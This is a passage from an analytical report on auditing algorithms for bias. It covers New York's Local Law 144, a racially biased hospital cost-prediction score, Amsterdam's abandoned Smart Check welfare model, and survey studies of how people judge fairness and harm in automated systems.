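Galdón-Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, a company that audits algorithms. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, which such companies could help provide. The firm also has a stake in New York's rules, because *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software the firm built to help employers comply with them. The inconsistencies are a good reason for another team to check the Barcelona figures, though these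 commercial interests do not make the figures wrong.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York was the first city to require audits of this kind of software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the employer must publish a summary of the audit, its data sources and the impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Penalties start at $500. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool, what it evaluates and how to request an alternative process.

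The auditor compares selection rates if the tool gives a yes or a no, and the share of each group that scores above the median if it gives a score. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores instead of shares above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both ways of comparing scores can miss bias because neither considers the whole range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The published ratio would be 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

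An audit that follows the law could also miss the disparities at pymetrics. City rules let a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating the ratios. A vendor with the same records as pymetrics could publish a reassuring pooled figure for Black applicants even though one position in ten showed adverse impact against them.

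Age is not among the required categories, so a tool that never selected anyone over 55 could pass an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process around it. Galdón-Clavell claims that an audit under the New York law would have found no discrimination in Barcelona, but an auditor who looked at shortlisting rates might have found a gap even without dividing the jobs by salary.

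Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audits from 391 employers. According to Galdón-Clavell's summary, 5% of the employers had posted one, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

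The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in a decision, so an employer that leaves the main role to human managers is exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The exemption also makes the 96% hard to interpret. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its managers play the main role, so the published audits may come mainly from employers with good results.

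The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Complaints are a weak way to find biased software, because an applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot calculate an impact ratio from it.

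The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It now has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The City Council has also ordered, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), a study of how these tools affect employees.

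The expected withdrawal of the federal guidelines would not by itself end the audits, because city law requires employers to publish impact ratios. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish them. But a vendor could still pool its data across jobs and employers unless the city also changed its guidance.

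## Case studies from health care and welfare

Hospital records contain diagnoses and blood tests, which show how ill a patient is regardless of what an algorithm predicted, whereas the pymetrics records could not show who would have done a job well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to examine software that chose patients for extra care.

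### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each place is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest at an academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

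The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. The developer assumed that the patients who would cost the most needed the most help.

Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients. A white patient with five conditions will cost $12,500, and a Black patient with six will cost $12,000. Software that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the Black patient lower, even though that patient is sicker.

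In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust and doctors' prejudices may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a white one.

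The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores against actual costs, which the software was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against illness instead. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and found that, at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 and white patients 3.8. Because a count is a poor measure of severity, they also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

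Demographic parity would have been even more misleading than calibration. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the group above the automatic cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be in that group. Under the four-fifths rule, an auditor would have suspected bias against *white* patients, whose impact ratio was about 0.63. Equal opportunity could also have missed the bias if the auditor had defined qualified patients as those with high costs. Sick patients who received little care would not have counted as qualified, so the metric would have reproduced the bias in the cost label.

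### What changing the target achieved

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got the 46.5% figure by simulating an exchange of patients. They compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and gave the Black patient the place if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the white and Black patients at the margin were equally healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, incorrectly present the increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

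The exchange only moves Black patients into the programme and white patients out, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stays out. Suppose a programme has four places, and just below the cut-off are a white patient with six conditions and two Black patients, one with five and one with four.

| | Conditions of the four patients selected | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | White 3, white 3, white 5, Black 6 | 25% |
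| After the exchange | Black 4, Black 5, white 5, Black 6 | 75% |
| Sickest four patients | White 5, Black 5, white 6, Black 6 | 50% |

The simulation also used illnesses that doctors had already recorded, whereas real software has to predict them. The 46.5% therefore measures how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick people equally at the cut-off, and a hospital that changed the target would probably not reach it.

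A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence of what changing the prediction target would do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, without using race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

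Changing the target lowered one measure of performance. Patients in the cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for the model that predicted chronic conditions. That is a substantial loss if the only aim is to find expensive patients. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they raise some other costs, such as primary care. The models performed more similarly on the other outcomes, so most of the loss was in predicting total spending, which matters less to the programmes' purpose.

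Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but their test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference may be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

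Later researchers have used the case to study how to choose labels and inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients such software finds. This choice matters because an input can improve a prediction of spending while revealing little about illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels before a developer commits to one. With 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, AEquity could identify which of the three outcomes would produce the least bias. But a developer still has to think of a better label and collect the data for it.

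*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. One case is enough to show that good calibration and a serious disparity can coexist in software that hospitals use, but it cannot show how large the disparity is elsewhere. Cost was, however, a common prediction target. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

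The study did not name the software or its developer, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight leading insurers declined to comment, so outsiders had little chance of finding out more. The study measured who would get a place in the programmes but did not measure whether the place improved anyone's health. It relies on the programmes' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

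### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted software to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors. A high score led to an investigation, rather than to extra help as it had at the hospital. Such software had a terrible reputation in the Netherlands. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

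Amsterdam had begun designing its own system, Smart Check, two years earlier. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and results from its use. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main account of their findings. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

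The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stresses that staff made every final decision. But investigations can delay payments that people urgently need, and more than half find nothing wrong.

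Smart Check's training label also had problems. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people who had already come under suspicion. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators had judged one ethnic group more harshly, the model could have learned the same bias.

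Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version under several definitions of fairness.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
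| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose to equalise the second row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly and thought the last row measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

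The false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy". If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being investigated, against 26% for a Dutch one. The false positive rate, in the third row, is closer to what such a person would care about.

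### Reweighting the data

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the results, which had no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

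To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. The other 60 Western applicants would count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so both groups would appear to have problems equally often. As with the mislabelled loans, this makes a model more accurate only if the labels were biased, and the city did not know whether they were.

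On the test data, the method nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

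### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended. Lighthouse Reports attributes this to a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants, who had problems much less often than the people in the training data. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but why the biases reversed is not as easily explained.

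Some of the reversal may be noise. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher, but the difference could still be due to chance (z = 1.4). With three times as many wrong flags in each group, the same relative gap would be statistically significant.

The accounts also disagree about performance. The journalists found that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, a platform that describes the project, reports that in the final evaluation Smart Check performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Performance is hard to judge partly because the pilot may not have had a proper comparison. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing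 the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside it.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager said the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, though he and others wanted another year to work on it. Groot Wassink later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

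### Whether to screen at all

Amsterdam's safeguards arguably worked, since the city published what it was doing, measured the results on real applicants and abandoned the system before it had affected many people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The safeguard that worked in Amsterdam was the live pilot, because the model had passed the earlier bias test. The Algorithm Register still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that Smart Check treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

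The other reading is that the city was measuring the wrong thing. Its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had told it to stop in March 2022. The council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the system disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables. Removing variables could not answer the objection about proportionality, which would apply even if the model treated every group identically. A model would satisfy the city's fairness definition whether it wrongly flagged 5% of every group or 50%.

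Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) similarly argues that Dutch national policy on algorithms cannot prevent another benefits scandal. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The reasons for stopping support the second reading. Groot Wassink acted on evidence of bias. If the gaps had been small and the accuracy good, the city would probably have continued without answering the objection about proportionality. But that objection also applies to human screening, and Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, readily agreed that the old system was discriminatory too, but she did not see this as an argument for the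 algorithm, because she wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants.

One pilot lasting a few months is not enough to show whether fair screening is possible. A different label or a higher cut-off might have produced a better model, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results when Lighthouse Reports asked for them. Amsterdam is also unlikely to be typical, because journalists could study its model closely only after the city agreed to share its code and run their tests. Still, the case shows that a model can pass a careful bias test and then show different biases in use.

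Better labels would help with any future attempt and with judging the caseworkers. In a 2024 draft letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. He planned to add random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, which the city could not learn from 3,400 investigations of people it already suspected. They would also require investigating some people the city had no reason to suspect.

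## Studies of how people experience errors and judge fairness

The case studies count people whom a system wrongly flagged or passed over. Researchers have to ask people, or watch how they react, to learn how such errors affect them and which errors they consider unfair. This matters most for representational harm, because metric designers often rely on their own intuition about who is hurt.

In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report four studies on software that recognises objects in photos, like the search function in a phone's photo album. They looked at false positives, such as a search for "oven" that returns a photo of a woman with no oven in it.

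### Which associations people see as stereotypes

The researchers first asked 80 Americans, half of them women, about the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photos. Each person considered 20 objects and said whether American society associates them with men, women or neither. For 13 objects, more than half of the people asked reported a stereotype, linking handbags and wine glasses with women, for example, and ties and trucks with men. Nobody reported one for 18 others, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards, though earlier researchers had criticised an image-recognition model partly because it linked keyboards with men.

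Only about 20 people judged each object, so the counts are rough. But the mismatch is a problem for metrics of "bias amplification", which measure how strongly an object is associated with one gender in the training photos and count any strengthening of that association in the model's predictions as bias. One such metric classes ovens, wine glasses and potted plants in COCO as biased towards men, while the participants associated all three with women. A developer who used it would try to stop the model from predicting ovens next to men, and might end up with more false predictions of ovens next to women.

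The metrics did worse on Open Images, a larger collection with 600 kinds of object. A new group of 120 participants marked 249 of these as stereotypes. Wang and colleagues took the 249 objects that each of two amplification metrics rated as most biased. Participants had marked only 124 of the objects chosen by one metric and 120 of those chosen by the other, while a random selection would include about 103 marked objects. The metrics also agreed with participants about which gender a marked object goes with only 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

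Participants who agreed that an object was stereotyped often disagreed about why. To explain the stereotype linking cats with women, some mentioned the phrase "cat lady" and others said that cats are feminine animals. Among those who explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% said that it excludes people from something, for instance by making others look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26% said that it dictates how people should behave.

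### Changed minds and hurt feelings

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm a stereotyped error can cause. It causes pragmatic harm when it worsens what people believe about the stereotyped group, how they feel towards it or how they treat it. Experiential harm is the distress people report. Either can occur without the other. For example, a woman may feel insulted by a search result that changes nobody's opinion of women.

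The researchers tested for pragmatic harm by having 600 people imagine that a page of eight search results came from their own phone. One group saw a search for "oven" with five correct photos and three photos of women without ovens. A second group saw men in place of the women. A third group saw the same photos as the first, but the search was for "bowl", which gave a neutral comparison because every photo with an oven also had a bowl. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

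Participants then estimated whether men or women use ovens more and who tends to be the homemaker, and rated women's warmth and competence. They answered questions about their feelings towards women and about benevolent sexism, which treats women as needing men's protection. They also tagged and captioned photos, as online workers do to prepare training data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted.

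This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. About 100 people saw each version of the page, so the experiment could detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. Two earlier experiments found that skewed image results change people's estimates of how many women do a job, but only slightly. Each photo in the new experiment also had a label showing whether the object was really there, which may have helped people discount the errors. And most people have known the stereotype about women and ovens since childhood, so one more example would add little to what they already believed. An experiment with obscure occupations, about which people had few preconceptions, did find an effect on beliefs.

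Wang and colleagues warn that years of similar results from many products could have an effect that a single page does not. Their experiment is not evidence of a long-term effect, and researchers would have to follow people over time to test for one.

The evidence for experiential harm is clearer. In one survey, 100 people rated, from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found different errors. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate how much errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how many points worse they rated errors that reinforce a stereotype than the other two kinds of error.

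| | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, compared with neutral errors | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| First survey, compared with errors that violate a stereotype | 0.28 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| Second survey, compared with neutral errors | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Second survey, compared with errors that violate a stereotype | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

In both surveys, women minded stereotype-reinforcing errors more than either alternative. For men in the first survey, neither difference was distinguishable from zero, although half of the stereotypes were about men.

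A woman is the best authority on whether an error makes her feel demeaned, so these ratings are evidence of a real, if modest, harm. But participants rated errors that the researchers presented to them rather than errors they had found in their own albums. Participants in the first survey also rated how harmful each error was to society, and these ratings were very close to their ratings of personal harm, so some participants may have been expressing disapproval more than hurt.

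### Men and cosmetics

In the second survey, men were more bothered by errors that violate a stereotype, such as a skirt "recognised" on a man, than by errors that reinforce one. To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated the 13 stereotyped objects that people can wear, such as lipstick, necklaces and football helmets, from the other 27. Men rated both kinds of error about the same for the objects that can't be worn. For the wearable ones, the published coefficients imply that men rated violating errors about 0.97 points worse than reinforcing ones, a difference nearly as large as any effect in the table. Women rated them about 0.20 points worse.

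A developer trying to minimise reported distress would therefore work harder to avoid false lipstick labels on photos of men than on photos of women. Wang and colleagues think this would be a mistake. They suggest the men's reaction may come from a feeling that manhood is easily lost and needs defending, or from hostility towards transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give it less weight.

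The principle is hard to dispute. A diner may be sincerely upset to see a gay couple at the next table, but the restaurant has no duty to move them. It is less certain that the principle applies to the men in this study, because the researchers did not ask them for their reasons and had not registered the hypothesis about wearable objects in advance. Some of the men may have expected to be laughed at. The women's ratings also showed the same pattern more weakly, so threatened manhood cannot be the whole explanation.

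A developer who discounts some feelings needs a standard other than feelings for choosing which ones. The developer can check whether participants' explanations give reasons that others can examine, such as that a stereotype restricts what people can do. By that standard, the women's complaint about ovens is stronger than a complaint about lipstick that amounts to wanting men to look like men.

### Where people and models disagree about harm

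Auditors often have language models judge whether a text is harmful. To see how well these judgments match people's, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages for *StereoTales*. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. The researchers recorded a link between two traits when the second was at least twice as common as usual among characters with the first and the difference was statistically significant. They found 1,580 links, some innocuous, such as old people being retired, and others offensive, such as rich characters being Jewish.

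Next, 247 people in the UK each rated 50 links from 1 to 5 on whether the links reinforced a harmful stereotype. A link counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced at least 20 harmful links, even Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.7% on BBQ. Gemini 3 Flash produced 45.

Raters separately judged whether each pattern was common in real life, because a realistic pattern can still do harm. For example, people with low incomes have less education on average, but Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a model that repeatedly portrays poor characters as uneducated can still reinforce class stigma.

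When the 23 models rated the same links, their average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62. Models rated links involving income, education, employment, religion, age or immigration status 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and links involving gender 0.12 points more harmful. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but the pattern was similar for American, European and Chinese models. It may reflect developers' long focus on gender bias. Education, employment and income were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful links, so an audit that uses a model as judge may be most lenient on the subjects where models' stories are most harmful.

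The human ratings are not very reliable, however. About 90% of the raters were white, and all of them lived in one country, so they could easily have missed stereotypes that matter in Hindi or Arabic. Only about eight people rated each link, and some results are odd. The link from living in a city to being childless averaged 4.3, higher than the 3.6 for the link from high income to being Jewish. The link between rural people and retirement counted as harmful with an average of 2.9, below the middle of the scale, which is possible only if a sizeable minority strongly disagreed with the rest. Le Jeune and colleagues accept that the ratings are one reference point among several, not an absolute moral judgement.

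### Whether people accept unequal accuracy

Surveys can also ask whether people think a system is fair. One use for them is to test the defence that a gap in error rates may arise without any discrimination, the statistical point known as infra-marginality. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, put a version of this to 85 people. Their scenario was a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a model would be if developers trained it on each race alone, then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). One of the 28 questions used these figures:

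| | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on one race only | 88% | 78% |
| Option 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Option 2 | 83% | 83% |
| Option 3 | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no accuracy figures for those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the option that kept the gap. Its lead over Option 2 was statistically significant, but its lead over Option 1 was less certain.

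This is a strange preference, because Option 3 is worse than Option 1 for Race B and no better for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the original figures and judged each system by how far it departed from them. Participants may also have doubted that Option 1 was possible, because a model trained only on Race B could not reach 88%.

People's preference for keeping the gap was also clearer when the race with lower accuracy had more training data, and they had no significant preference when it had less. This is reasonable, since a hospital can collect more data, whereas low accuracy despite plenty of data suggests that the cases are harder to diagnose. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept gaps they see as legitimate. But the researchers inferred this from the pattern of ratings, because the questions included no explanation of why a gap existed.

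The participants were also far from typical, as the researchers recruited them through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as answering too quickly or giving nearly the same rating to everything. That last rule could exclude someone who sincerely thought all three options equally fair. The participants were not judging a system that might miss their own cancer, so the survey doesn't show whether patients for whom a system works less well would accept the same justification.

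### Favouring people who have faced discrimination

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, used larger and more varied samples in two experiments, one on hiring with 598 US residents and one on bail with 595. Participants read about an algorithm that recommends whom to interview or release. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group ("fair"), gave priority to groups that have historically faced discrimination ("affirmative"), or gave priority to historically favoured groups ("discriminatory"). A control version did not mention how the algorithm treated groups.

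In both experiments, participants rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones for fairness, objectivity, trust and support. They rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one in hiring, but rated the two about equally low in bail.

These averages include some disagreement about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals liked it about as much as the fair one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. In bail, non-white participants rated it more favourably than white participants did. These differences were small compared with the overall differences between algorithms. Excluding variation explained by other factors, the type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. Its interaction with politics in hiring, and with race in bail, accounted for about 2%.

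Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who has suffered injustice. The descriptions named no groups, so the researchers asked participants which marginalised groups came to mind. About 82% mentioned racial minorities and 16% mentioned people with low incomes. Liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities in both experiments, and white participants were less likely to mention them in the bail experiment. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because people's politics could separately affect their beliefs about injustice and their view of the algorithm.

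One result counts against a simple version of it. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail, and this made no significant difference to their ratings. Two paragraphs may be too little to change a settled opinion, but a company probably won't gain much support for an affirmative algorithm by explaining the history.

Developers cannot use the fair algorithm's popularity to choose a metric. Selection rates and error rates can both be unequal even when an algorithm treats similar applicants alike, and the experiments did not cover either. Lima and colleagues cite other surveys that did, and the answers varied by setting. People preferred equal false positive rates for bail, but wanted both true and false positive rates to be equal for predictions of child maltreatment.

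### Choosing between accuracy and fairness

None of these participants had to give up accuracy to get fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans to consider such trade-offs. Each person read about an automated system used for one of four purposes. The choice between fairness and accuracy had four options: a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, one with moderate bias and slight inaccuracy, one with slight bias and moderate inaccuracy, and one that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results.

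| | Chose strong bias, otherwise correct | Chose moderate bias, slightly incorrect | Total favouring accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Medical insurance | 45% | 33% | 78% |
| Mortgages | 43% | 32% | 75% |
| Job applications | 37% | 31% | 68% |

Participants appeared to favour accuracy overwhelmingly, but to get a system with no bias, they had to accept highly incorrect results. In the four public programmes described earlier, equalising the true positive rates changed precision by less than one percentage point. The survey gave participants no way to say that they would accept such a small change in exchange for equal rates.

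The wording probably also increased support for accuracy. Brunettes do not bring a history of discrimination to mind, and Bosri and colleagues wrote "favors" to avoid pushing people towards the socially acceptable answer. They acknowledge that other wording might have changed the results. One participant explained that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". That may be true of a lenient sentence, which takes nothing from other prisoners, but it is false when an employer hires a brunette for her hair, because the employer has turned somebody else away.

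Many participants also rejected the idea that accuracy and fairness are opposites. They thought it unfair for a low-risk borrower of any group to pay too much interest because of a mistake, so when they favored accuracy, it was partly for the sake of fairness.

Participants answered less consistently on other trade-offs. When fairness was weighed against the risk that an employee could work out whether someone's sensitive information was in the training data, 76% put fairness first for job applications but only 40% did for mortgages. However, the sensitive information for jobs was a criminal record, which some participants thought an employer should know about anyway, while for mortgages it was membership of a minority. The gap may therefore reflect how much people cared about keeping each kind of information private more than how much they cared about fairness.

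Participants also did not have the option of doing without the system. In a separate question about hiring, 76% found it acceptable for people to make the decision and 44% found it acceptable to automate it.

### Approval and justice

Even a well-designed survey could not show that a popular rule is just. If 80% of people accepted a biased sentencing tool for the sake of accuracy, the other 20% might include most of the defendants it would treat unjustly. Average ratings also depend on who takes part. Two-thirds of the participants in the hiring and bail experiments were white, and white participants viewed the affirmative bail algorithm less favourably, so its low rating mostly reflects their views. A poll of white residents in Jackson might well have shown support for closing the swimming pools, but this would not have weakened the black residents' complaint.

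Public opinion also matters because courts and hospitals need people to trust the systems they use. Tong and colleagues point out that a parity rule can undermine this trust if the people it affects find the rule unfair. Surveys can also show developers that not everyone understands fairness as equal error rates.

The reasons people give may be more useful than their votes, because others can check whether a reason is good. Amsterdam could have assessed its Participation Council's argument that the screening was disproportionate without knowing how many welfare recipients agreed with it.

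## Rules for deciding how much performance to give up

People's reasons for accepting or rejecting a trade-off often reflect a few rules that philosophers have debated for decades. The rules can lead to different choices even when everybody agrees on the facts.

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three models for finding patients who need extra care. There are 1,000 such patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The models cost the same and raise the same number of false alarms.

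| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in group A | 720 (90%) | 672 (84%) | 560 (70%) |
| Found in group B | 140 (70%) | 156 (78%) | 140 (70%) |
| Total found | 860 | 828 | 700 |
| Gap between groups | 20 points | 6 points | 0 |

### Equal rates or the largest total

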